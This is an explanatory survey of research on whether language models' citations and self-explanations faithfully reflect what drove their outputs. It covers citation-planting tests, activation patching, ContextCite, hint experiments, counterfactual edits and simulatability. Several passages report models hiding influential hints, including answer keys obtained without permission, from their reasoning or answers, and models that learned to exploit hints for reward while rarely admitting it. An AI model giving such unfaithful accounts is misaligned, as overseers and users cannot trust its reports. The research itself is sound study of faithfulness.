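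The experiment also had no control showing how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with this control on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted four words from the model's answer in a relevant passage that it had not cited for that claim. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words the rate was zero, because the model had the original context again and so gave the original answer.

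The control mattered more for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Without planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages that it was already citing. After planting, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time, which would have looked like strong evidence of post-hoc citation without the control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right claim, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

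These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, and the difference in counting doesn't fully explain the gap. Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, including those whose wording didn't reappear. With nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers, so counting only those answers would raise 14.0% to about 23% at most. The two experiments also used different models, prompts and planted phrases, any of which could account for the rest of the gap.

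One of Khan and Bhuyan's examples shows why their results are hard to interpret. The model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. But the summary was about the Joker, so the added words brought it close to stating the answer. They concede that a model told to answer from the passages might cite the summary because of that instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

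The test shows that planting a few words can change which source a model cites, which is a good reason not to treat citations as a reliable record of where an answer came from. It doesn't show which passage the model used before or after the words were planted. The Ledger article may have produced the answer both times.

Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, rewarding them mainly for correct final answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, although the experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than about seven points. One did slightly worse on the web-based questions.

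### What makes a model open a citation

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, tested what triggers a citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the result.

Van Dort and Heuss used two runs that differed as little as possible. Both asked the model for the capital of Uganda. In the first, the model received the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In the second, the document stated an unrelated fact of the same form and length. The instructions told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After naming the capital, the model should therefore open a square bracket in the first run and write a full stop in the second. Van Dort and Heuss measured its preference by subtracting the full stop's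 logit from the bracket's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

They then repeated the run with the unrelated document, but replaced the activations at one place with those from the run with the relevant document. The rest of the computation continued as normal, and they recorded how far the preference moved:

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated).

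Suppose the bracket leads by 4 with the relevant document and trails by 2 with the unrelated one. If copying one component's activations from the relevant run into the unrelated run gives the bracket a lead of 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the copy restored half of the difference. Copying from the unrelated run into the relevant one tests whether the model needs the component to cite.

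Van Dort and Heuss traced citations to a large group of attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately, rather than a single component. The first-layer MLP changed the activations for "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reached the word "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activations at that word between the two runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both. Those activations apparently record that the name has already appeared in the document.

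In the middle layers, many heads each contributed modestly. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This would be expected if the model cites only when several conditions all hold. Later components added up these signals and raised the bracket's score relative to the full stop's.

Van Dort and Heuss then scaled these components' outputs. When they multiplied the outputs of citation-promoting components by 1.2, the model produced more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. Multiplying the outputs of the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but made the answers slightly less accurate. Across the whole set of questions, stronger outputs led to more correct citations but also more unwarranted ones.

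They suggest that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering and depends on shallow cues such as matching names. Their evidence is that the activations at the answer itself were not among the strongest influences on the citation. But they did not map the components that produce the answer, so they could not check how far these overlap with the citation components. One of their results suggests some overlap. On harder questions that required several documents, strengthening the citation components increased the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, and also the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

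The choice of documents may also have exaggerated the role of names. Only the relevant document mentioned Uganda, so a model would have treated the two documents differently whether it looked for the answer or only matched names. A document about Uganda's rivers would distinguish these explanations, because it would contain the name but not the capital.

Even if citing is a separate process from answering, the citations could usually be faithful, as long as the cues that trigger them are normally present when the model uses the document. They would be unfaithful when names in the answer match the document but the answer comes from memory, and nobody could identify these cases by reading the output.

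### Removing sentences at random

Another approach is to ignore the model's own citations and measure how much each passage contributed to a statement. If the model used a sentence, removing it from the context should make the model less likely to generate the same statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) turns this idea into a practical method for finding the sources that caused a statement, whether or not they support it.

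The method starts with a statement the model has already written. A program deletes source sentences at random, keeping each with a probability of one half, and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same statement without the deleted sentences. After repeating this many times, it uses regression to estimate each sentence's contribution, much as regression recovered the weights behind the editor's scores. The regression predicts the statement's log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the statement's probability, because a linear formula could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

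Suppose the source consists of sentences A (the trial), C (the knee pain) and D (the council's funding), and the model has written "some walkers dropped out injured", citing C. Keeping or deleting each sentence gives only eight versions of the source, so a program can try them all. In this invented example, deleting D never makes a difference, which leaves four distinct results.

| Sentences kept, with or without D | Probability of the clause | Log-odds (rounded) |
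|---|---|---|
| A and C | 95% | 3 |
| C | 73% | 1 |
| A | 27% | −1 |
| Neither | 5% | −3 |

The log-odds average 2 with C and −2 without it, so C has a weight of 4. They average 1 with A and −1 without it, so A has a weight of 2. We can compare these weights with the model's citation.

| Sentence | Weight | Did the model cite it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | No |
| C | 4 | Yes |
| D | 0 | No |

The citation to C passes the test because C supports the clause and also made the model more likely to write it. But the citation is an incomplete report because A also contributed, even though A mentions no injuries. If C's weight had been close to zero, the citation would still have been correct, but the model might have added it after the fact.

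Real documents are much longer, but most statements depend on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore used LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero and needs fewer trials. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a source of 98 sentences. They tested the method on news summaries and two sets of questions, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. It predicted the effects of deletions better than methods based on attention, gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input) or text similarity.

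The method measures the probability of the exact wording. Deleting a sentence might make the model write "hurt" instead of "injured", which would lower that probability even though the model had selected the same fact. The weights therefore reflect both which facts the model selected and how it condensed them. They also apply only to statements that the model wrote. A weight of zero for D means that D did not affect the clause about injuries, but it doesn't show whether the model treated the council's funding as unimportant.

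Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe other ways the weights can mislead. Deleting a sentence that introduces a man named Charlie can make a later "he" refer to somebody else. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement may depend on the first, and the weights may show no link to the source. A passage that supports a statement may also get a low weight if the model could have produced the statement without it.

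Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that removal tests need, or to extend them. *AttriBoT* (2024) returned to deleting one passage at a time and found faster ways to approximate the results. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) compares the model's whole range of likely next tokens with and without a passage, which avoids fitting a formula. It also describes work from the same year that used removal tests to fine-tune a model, which seems a more direct way to encourage faithful citations than rewarding correct answers.

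*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studied how many model runs are needed to estimate the effect of each individual deletion. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to long conversations with AI agents. ContextCite took 64 passes through the conversation per use, compared with one for an attention-based method, but was not consistently more accurate.

### Passages that repeat each other

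Removal tests can miss a model's reliance on a fact that the source states more than once, as reports with an abstract and a conclusion often do. Suppose the walking text ended with another sentence, F: "Knee injuries led eleven participants to withdraw." Suppose also that, as long as A stays in place, the log-odds of the clause about injuries are 3 if the source contains C, F or both, and −1 if it contains neither. Deleting only C or only F leaves the log-odds at 3, so someone who tested one sentence at a time would wrongly conclude that the clause depends on neither.

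Random deletions do better because they sometimes remove both sentences. The log-odds average 3 with C and 1 without it, so C gets a weight of 2, and F gets the same. Their weights add up to the 4 that C had alone. But the linear formula no longer fits well. It predicts 4 when the source contains both sentences, 2 when it contains one and 0 when it contains neither, and each prediction is off by 1.

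*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such repetition is in questions about long PDF documents. For about 20% of the questions in the main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place the dataset's creators had marked. A check by two human reviewers suggested that the true figure was closer to a third. Repetition was most common in financial reports, where it affected 14 of 26 questions.

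The researchers then gave four models extracts in which the fact appeared more than once. When they covered the marked place, between 76% and 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering one place made no difference but covering them all made the answer wrong. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, and some answers stayed correct because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

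A faithful citation can also look unfaithful when the fact appears in two places. One existing safeguard hides the passage that a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had cited the marked places, this check would have rejected 86% of its correct answers when the fact had a copy, compared with 16% when it did not. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts the method of deleting one part of the context at a time to decide whether information came from the context or from memory. If no deletion makes the answer less likely, its rule attributes the information to memory, which would be wrong if the model had read a fact that appeared in two places.

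Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite divided the credit among copies of a passage, much as in the worked example. The marked passage received about a third of its normal score, but all the copies together received about as much as a single passage without copies. They also had a model search for copies so that a program could cover them as a group. Covering the group closed 78% of the gap between covering only the marked passage and covering every known copy.

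Some researchers divide the credit using Shapley values, which average a passage's contribution over every possible order of adding the passages. In the example, whichever of C and F comes first contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 2. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this calculation is practical only for a small number of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses a faster version that favours the more relevant of two overlapping sources. It relies on a language model's ratings of how well each source supports the answer, so it may be a fair way to share credit among publishers, but it does not measure which sources the answering model used.

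None of these methods can show which copy the model read. As Yuan and colleagues point out, covering C, F or both gives the same results whichever one the model relied on, so no removal test can confirm or refute a citation of F. This hardly matters for checking the fact about knee injuries, but it matters more for finding out whether the model reads to the end of a document, because a model that took everything from the abstract could still cite the conclusion.

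## Changing the input and checking whether the explanation follows

A researcher can delete a sentence from the source to find out whether a model's statement depended on it, then compare the result with the model's citations. To test an explanation in ordinary words, the researcher changes the input, sees whether the output changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions the change. Nisbett and Wilson tested people in much the same way, but they had to compare groups, because someone who has read one version of a story can't read another as if for the first time. A model can read each version with no memory of the others, so a researcher can test its explanation of a single decision.

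### Influence and mention

The simplest version of the test adds one word to a question. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on 75 models with three sets of short questions. In one set, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a description, contradicts it or does neither. A program inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, and the researchers kept only the 5% of insertions that a language model rated most natural. Each tested model then answered the altered question in a new conversation and explained its answer.

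One description had a teacher telling her students to be quiet in a museum, and the statement was that she wanted them to enjoy a field trip. Qwen2.5-72B answered that the description neither supported nor contradicted the statement. When the program changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model switched to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the exultation. In another case, the program described a building as "greyish", and the probability the model gave to an old man being outdoors rose from 0.2% to 94%. Its explanation mentioned only that he was sweeping the ground, not the colour of the building.

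An insertion has influence if it changes the answer. An explanation mentions the insertion if it includes the inserted word. Suppose 40 of 100 insertions change the answer. The explanations mention 30 of those 40, and also 20 of the 60 that have no influence.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No influence | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

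The correlation between two yes-or-no measures is known as phi (φ). To calculate it, multiply the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (30 × 40 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 60 × 50 × 50) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41.

These explanations are some evidence, but not much, of whether an insertion had influence. Before reading one, a reader would put the chance of influence at 40%. That chance rises to 60% (30 of 50) if the explanation mentions the insertion and falls to 20% (10 of 50) if it doesn't.

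### Why mentioning everything earns no credit

In an older version of the test, Atanasova and colleagues (2023) counted only the insertions that had an effect. The model in the example would score 30 out of 40, or 75%. But a model that copied the whole question into every explanation would score 100%. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) pointed out this flaw and proposed a correlation instead, because a useful explanation also has to leave out what had no effect.

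If the model mentions all 100 insertions, the first column of the table becomes 40 and 60 and the second becomes 0 and 0. The top of the formula is then 40 × 0 − 0 × 60 = 0. The bottom is also 0, so the correlation is undefined and the model earns no credit. A model that mentions a random half of the insertions would mention about 20 of the 40 and 30 of the 60, so the top would again be about 20 × 30 − 20 × 30 = 0.

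The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how often insertions influence the answer. On one set of questions, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. If the model in the example still mentioned 75% of the influential insertions and 33% of the others, but only 1.4% were influential, φ would drop from 0.41 to about 0.10. Mentions of insertions that had no influence would then be the main reason for a low φ, so shorter explanations tend to score higher. Qwen's explanations did score higher when the researchers asked for concise ones.

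Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another measure based on the two mention rates. They ask for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", plot the two rates for each length, and calculate the area under the curve. With only one length, the area for the example would be (1 + 0.75 − 0.33)/2 = 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 means that mentions carry no information and 1 is perfect. The area does not depend on how rare influence is. On this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones from the same family.

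However, Siegel and colleagues warn that the questions were everyday ones, where an accurate model has little reason to explain its answer falsely. Their program also counted a mention whenever the explanation contained the inserted word or another form of it, so an explanation that called the building greyish would have counted even if it didn't suggest that the colour mattered.

### Adapting the test to summaries

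It is easy to see whether a change in the input affects the answer to a question with three possible answers. It is harder with a summary, which changes a little on almost every run. To test a summariser, a researcher has to choose a particular outcome, such as whether the summary of the walking text names the city council. She can then insert, delete or move a fact, and ask for many summaries of each version to separate the effect of the edit from chance. The numbers in this table are invented.

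| Version of the source | Summaries that name the council (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| Original, with the council in the fourth sentence | 2 |
| Council sentence moved up to second place | 11 |
| Council sentence adds that the council chose the walkers | 3 |

If moving the sentence made no difference, the 13 summaries in the first two rows that name the council would be split between those rows by chance. A gap of nine or more would then occur only about six times in a thousand, so the sentence's position almost certainly mattered. The difference between 2 and 3 could easily be chance, although 20 summaries are too few to rule out a small effect.

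The researcher can now compare these results with the model's stated reason for leaving out the council. If that reason is that funding doesn't affect the result, the model should have named the council more often in the third version, where the council could have affected the result by choosing the walkers. The position of the sentence should have made no difference. The results suggest the opposite on both points, so this explanation looks unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

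The researcher could score many explanations at once by repeating this for hundreds of edits and correlating the size of each edit's effect with whether the model's explanations mention the factor that changed. Moving the council sentence, for example, raised the rate from 10% to 55%, an effect of 45 percentage points. *The Probabilities Also Matter* used a similar graded measure, based on how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved. The researcher should collect an explanation with every summary, because a model may also give different reasons on different runs.

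The same method can test reports about condensation. Suppose the model says it wrote "some walkers" because only eleven dropped out. The researcher can change the number in the source to eighty. If the model still writes "some walkers", the small number was probably not the reason.

Edits to a source have side effects. Moving one sentence changes the position of others, and deleting a fact leaves room in the summary for another. It helps to include a control edit that should make no difference, such as rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, and to treat only effects larger than the control's as influence.

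### Position in the source

The position of information in the source is a good test case because it can strongly affect a summary, but hardly anyone would give it as a reason for including something. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models answering questions about long inputs did best when the relevant information was near the beginning or the end. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in summaries by six models. They first traced pairs of neighbouring words from each summary back to the source. In most of the datasets they used, summaries written by people drew heavily on the opening of the source, as one would expect if writers put important points first. The models' summaries generally drew on the opening much more heavily than people's did.

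That comparison can't fully separate position from importance, so Ravaut and colleagues also moved the important material. They put one relevant document among four or six unrelated ones, trying it in every position. They labelled each document as relevant or irrelevant and told the model to summarise only the relevant one. The summaries were noticeably worse when it was neither first nor last. Two of the models did best when it came first, one when it came last, and the other three did well with either. GPT-3.5 rated some of the summaries. Its ratings for coherence were the same wherever the document was, but its ratings for how much of the document they conveyed were lower when it was in the middle, so a reader couldn't tell from the writing itself that content was missing.

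In a second experiment, Ravaut and colleagues kept the first and last documents and replaced everything in between with unrelated text. The models kept 89% to 98% of their original scores with seven documents and 78% to 90% with five. The researchers concluded that models largely ignore the middle. But models that received only the first and last documents kept at least 91% of their scores, so the original middle documents may have added little that the scoring could detect. The experiment that moved the relevant document is therefore better evidence about whether models ignore the middle.

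Later work suggests that the effect varies widely. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how similar summaries were to each part of their sources. The average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle, depending on the model and the texts. The difference is small, but a measure of overall similarity could easily miss the loss of a single fact. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews evidence that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the bias also depends on the task and input length.

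Even a modest effect of input order matters when it changes whose views a summary represents. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers grouped tweets by dialect, and the summaries could favour whichever group came first. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises the same concern about parliamentary debates, where a summary that neglected the middle would neglect the people who spoke then.

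*Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces models' neglect of the middle of their input to training. Models trained to recall information from anywhere in the input favoured the beginning, those trained on tasks that mostly required recent information favoured the end, and those trained on both neglected the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tests current models by placing the relevant document at one of five positions among 20. It tests question answering in several languages, so it doesn't directly measure what a model leaves out of a summary.

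Ravaut and colleagues did not ask their models how they had chosen what to include. A model could have named a passage's position as a reason only if it had some way of detecting how position affected its choices, and its training would have given it little encouragement to mention position. A researcher could move a passage and then ask for an explanation to find out whether models ever mention it.

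### Hints that change an answer

Researchers have studied unreported influences more thoroughly by giving models hints. Most of these experiments examine the reasoning that many models write before answering, which is a form of concurrent report. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

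Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning depended on the hint. Young also tried searching for keywords such as "professor" first and sending only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

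| What the hint says | Influential cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
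| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. The large disagreement over the professor probably arose because the models often discussed the professor's opinion without presenting it as their reason. Similarly, a summariser could write "the user seems interested in injuries" in its reasoning and then give a medical reason for including the knee pain.

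These percentages, like the 75% in the worked example, cover only hints that had influence. A model could therefore score well by discussing every hint, including those it ignored, although asking whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint makes this harder. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed to the suggested one by chance, which would make a model look less faithful than it is. Running each question several times without a hint would show how often answers change by chance.

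The details of an experiment can change the result a lot. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment but 39% in the one by Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging differed, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Whether a hint is harmful or helpful also seems to matter. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most influences on a summary are harmless, so a model might not mention them.

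Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement when they write the answer. But the prompt asked them to select an answer, so many may have given their choice without explaining it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

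Influences outside the laboratory can be subtler than a stolen answer key. Siegel and colleagues describe a study of eight models that assessed applications for jobs, loans and university places. Changing one detail at a time showed that fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing could affect the models' decisions without appearing in their explanations.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

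A researcher can ask the model to propose an edit instead of choosing one herself. If the model says it left out the council because funding doesn't affect the result, she can ask what change to the source would have made it keep the council. The answer is a self-generated counterfactual, and she can test it by making the change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), whose title states its conclusion, stresses that the model has to judge the altered text in a new conversation, because its original answer may affect the new one if it is still in the context.

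*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from two families, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged how two sentences were related. They then tried to change their own answer by editing each text as little as possible, and classified the edited version. The researchers counted an edit as faithful if the answer changed.

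Larger models succeeded much more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate. This can only be a rough average over the sizes tested, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

The results also depended on how the researchers asked for the edit. In one version, the model first had to identify the reasons for its answer, then edit the text accordingly. These edits were smaller, and more of them fell within the passages that people had marked as relevant, which made the explanations more plausible. But they changed the model's answer less often than edits it made without this step, so the explanations were less faithful.

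A successful edit is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. Anybody who understands a negative film review can make it positive by changing "terrible" to "wonderful", and almost any competent model will then change its answer. To test for privileged access, a researcher would need to compare the edits a model proposes for itself with those another model proposes for it. Kalyvas and colleagues regard successful edits as useful evidence of what a model relies on, but not as direct access to its reasoning.

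Their tasks had only two possible answers, whereas testing a summary would require repeated runs. Suppose the model says it would have named the council if the council had chosen the walkers. In the invented results above, this change raised the number of summaries naming the council from 2 to only 3 out of 20, so the model's answer would fail the test.

### Reports that change with the wording

An explanation may also depend on how someone describes the situation. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models a data-entry task that was impossible because the system rejected everything they submitted. With each action, the models had to rate their own discomfort from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing internal caches and relieving "processing strain" but only returned a message.

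After using this tool, the models gave ratings that were 1.17 points lower on average, although they were no closer to finishing the task. A tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the message neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the effect persisted even under instructions to ignore such language and report only on their progress. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool under those instructions, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

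Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written whatever rating suited the description, in which case the reports were unfaithful. Or the description may have changed something inside the models, which they then reported faithfully, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two, but either way the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

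These ratings describe a state, not a reason for a choice, so they aren't direct evidence about how models explain their summaries. But a similar experiment on summaries could avoid the second interpretation. The researcher would let the model finish its summary, then tell it either that the system favours statistical findings or that it favours practical advice, and ask why it left out the council. Because the description comes after the summary, it cannot have affected the model's choices. If the stated reason changes with the description, at least some of the reasons must be wrong or incomplete.

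### The objection from unpredictability

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on changing the input are not suited to language models. A model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. Even removing a comma can change an answer, so two inputs that look equivalent to a person may not be equivalent for the model. Altered texts can also sound unnatural and provoke unusual behaviour, such as a refusal. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision the researcher wants to study.

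Researchers can reduce the first problem by making the model always choose the likeliest next token, as Siegel and colleagues did. This removes the deliberate randomness, but small numerical differences can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. It also produces only one of the summaries that a user might have received. Repeated sampling gives a better picture because researchers can compare how often a fact appears in summaries of each version. Ravaut and colleagues found similar position effects with three different methods of choosing tokens, which suggests that the effects did not come from one particular kind of randomness.

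Because a model can be sensitive to a change as small as a comma, these tests need trivial edits as controls. If trivial edits change how often the council appears in the summary by 5 percentage points and moving the sentence changes it by 45, position clearly has an effect. If a comma has a large effect, it influenced the summary, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete. But few readers would want to hear about commas, so researchers may reasonably test only the kinds of influence readers care about, as long as they state which ones they tested.

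The simplest way to stop an explanation from affecting the summary is to ask for it without warning after the model has written the summary. This does not work for concurrent reports, but a researcher can test whether thinking aloud changes what the model keeps by having it summarise the same source many times both with and without a request to think aloud.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, in which case removing the words that an explanation credits has no effect. They concede that this result can be evidence against the explanation. As with citations, though, removal can mislead when the source repeats a fact.

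### Training models to mention what influenced them

A test that measures whether an explanation mentions the right things can also provide a reward for training. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this way. They inserted two kinds of text into the input, random words and opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

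For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations. An explanation earned 1 point if it mentioned an insertion that had influence or left out one that had none, and 0 otherwise. Training then made the explanations that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. Under this rule, the model in the worked example would earn 30 + 40 = 70 points from its 100 explanations. The researchers made sure half the insertions had influence, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn only 50 points.

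Before training, the correlation between influence and mention was close to zero. Training on random words raised it to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The paper reports 0.66 and 0.61 with opinions, but it gives the same two figures for a different experiment on opinions, so one pair may be a mistake. The results for random words are safer to rely on.

In that other experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On random words, the correlation between these predictions and the actual influence rose to about 0.54 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. Yet when asked to explain their answers, the same models usually didn't mention the influence. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it when explaining an answer, and leaving it out doesn't prove that the model couldn't have reported it.

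The models trained to mention influences also did so on two sets of questions they had not seen in training, with correlations of up to 0.69. They were much worse at transferring the skill to a new kind of insertion. Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions after training only on random words, but it did not improve on random words after training on opinions. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues take Llama's result as a hint that it had learned part of a general rule, but they can't explain why the two models differed.

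The gains may also overstate how well the models learned to explain themselves. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions influenced the model's answers, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model's answers changing to fit the old labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the original model's decisions or the trained model's. The explanations became shorter with training. The researchers did not measure whether the models still answered the questions as well.

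Even with up-to-date labels, a high score would not establish privileged access, because a model might learn which kinds of words tend to change answers, and another model could learn this from the same examples. Extending the method to summaries would also require many more outputs. Cheah and colleagues needed two answers to label an insertion, one with it and one without, whereas the invented test of the council sentence took 40 summaries to establish a single influence.

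## Whether a model's explanation helps predict what it will do

An experiment like the one with the council sentence tests one reason at a time, and the researcher has to choose each edit. To score many explanations at once, she can test whether they help people predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model says it leaves out funders because funding doesn't affect results. If that explanation is accurate, someone who has read it should be better at predicting how the model will summarise the next trial report.

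### Measuring what an explanation adds

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) used it to evaluate language models' explanations of how they classified things. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Asked whether dolphins swim, a model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

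Some behaviour is easy to predict without an explanation, so a researcher also needs to know how well observers do without one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have each observer predict a model's answer to a new question twice. The observer first sees only the original question, the model's answer and the new question, then sees the model's explanation as well. The rise in accuracy is the raw gain. Since an observer who is already right 90% of the time can't improve by more than 10 points, they divide the raw gain by the room for improvement:

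normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For Claude Opus 4.5, the observers were right 74.0% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. The raw gain is 7.4 points out of a possible 26, so the normalised gain is about 28%. For Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 70.1%. That raw gain of 6.3 points is nearly as large, but it is out of a possible 36.2, so the normalised gain is only about 17.5%. A negative normalised gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions worse.

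### A positive result for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made two-way decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Six of the seven sets of cases came from tables of records, which a program turned into short descriptions. For each case, the researchers picked another record from the same table that differed in no more than two features. This avoided impossible edits such as a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40, which an earlier method had produced. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, and five language models acted as the observers.

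Overall, every model's explanations helped observers predict its decisions. Raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gains varied widely by type of decision, with normalised gains averaging 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's normalised gain was −30.4%, meaning its explanations made observers' predictions worse.

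In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. For between 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. A model that writes summaries could mislead readers in the same way if it said it left out one sponsor as irrelevant, then named the sponsor in the next summary.

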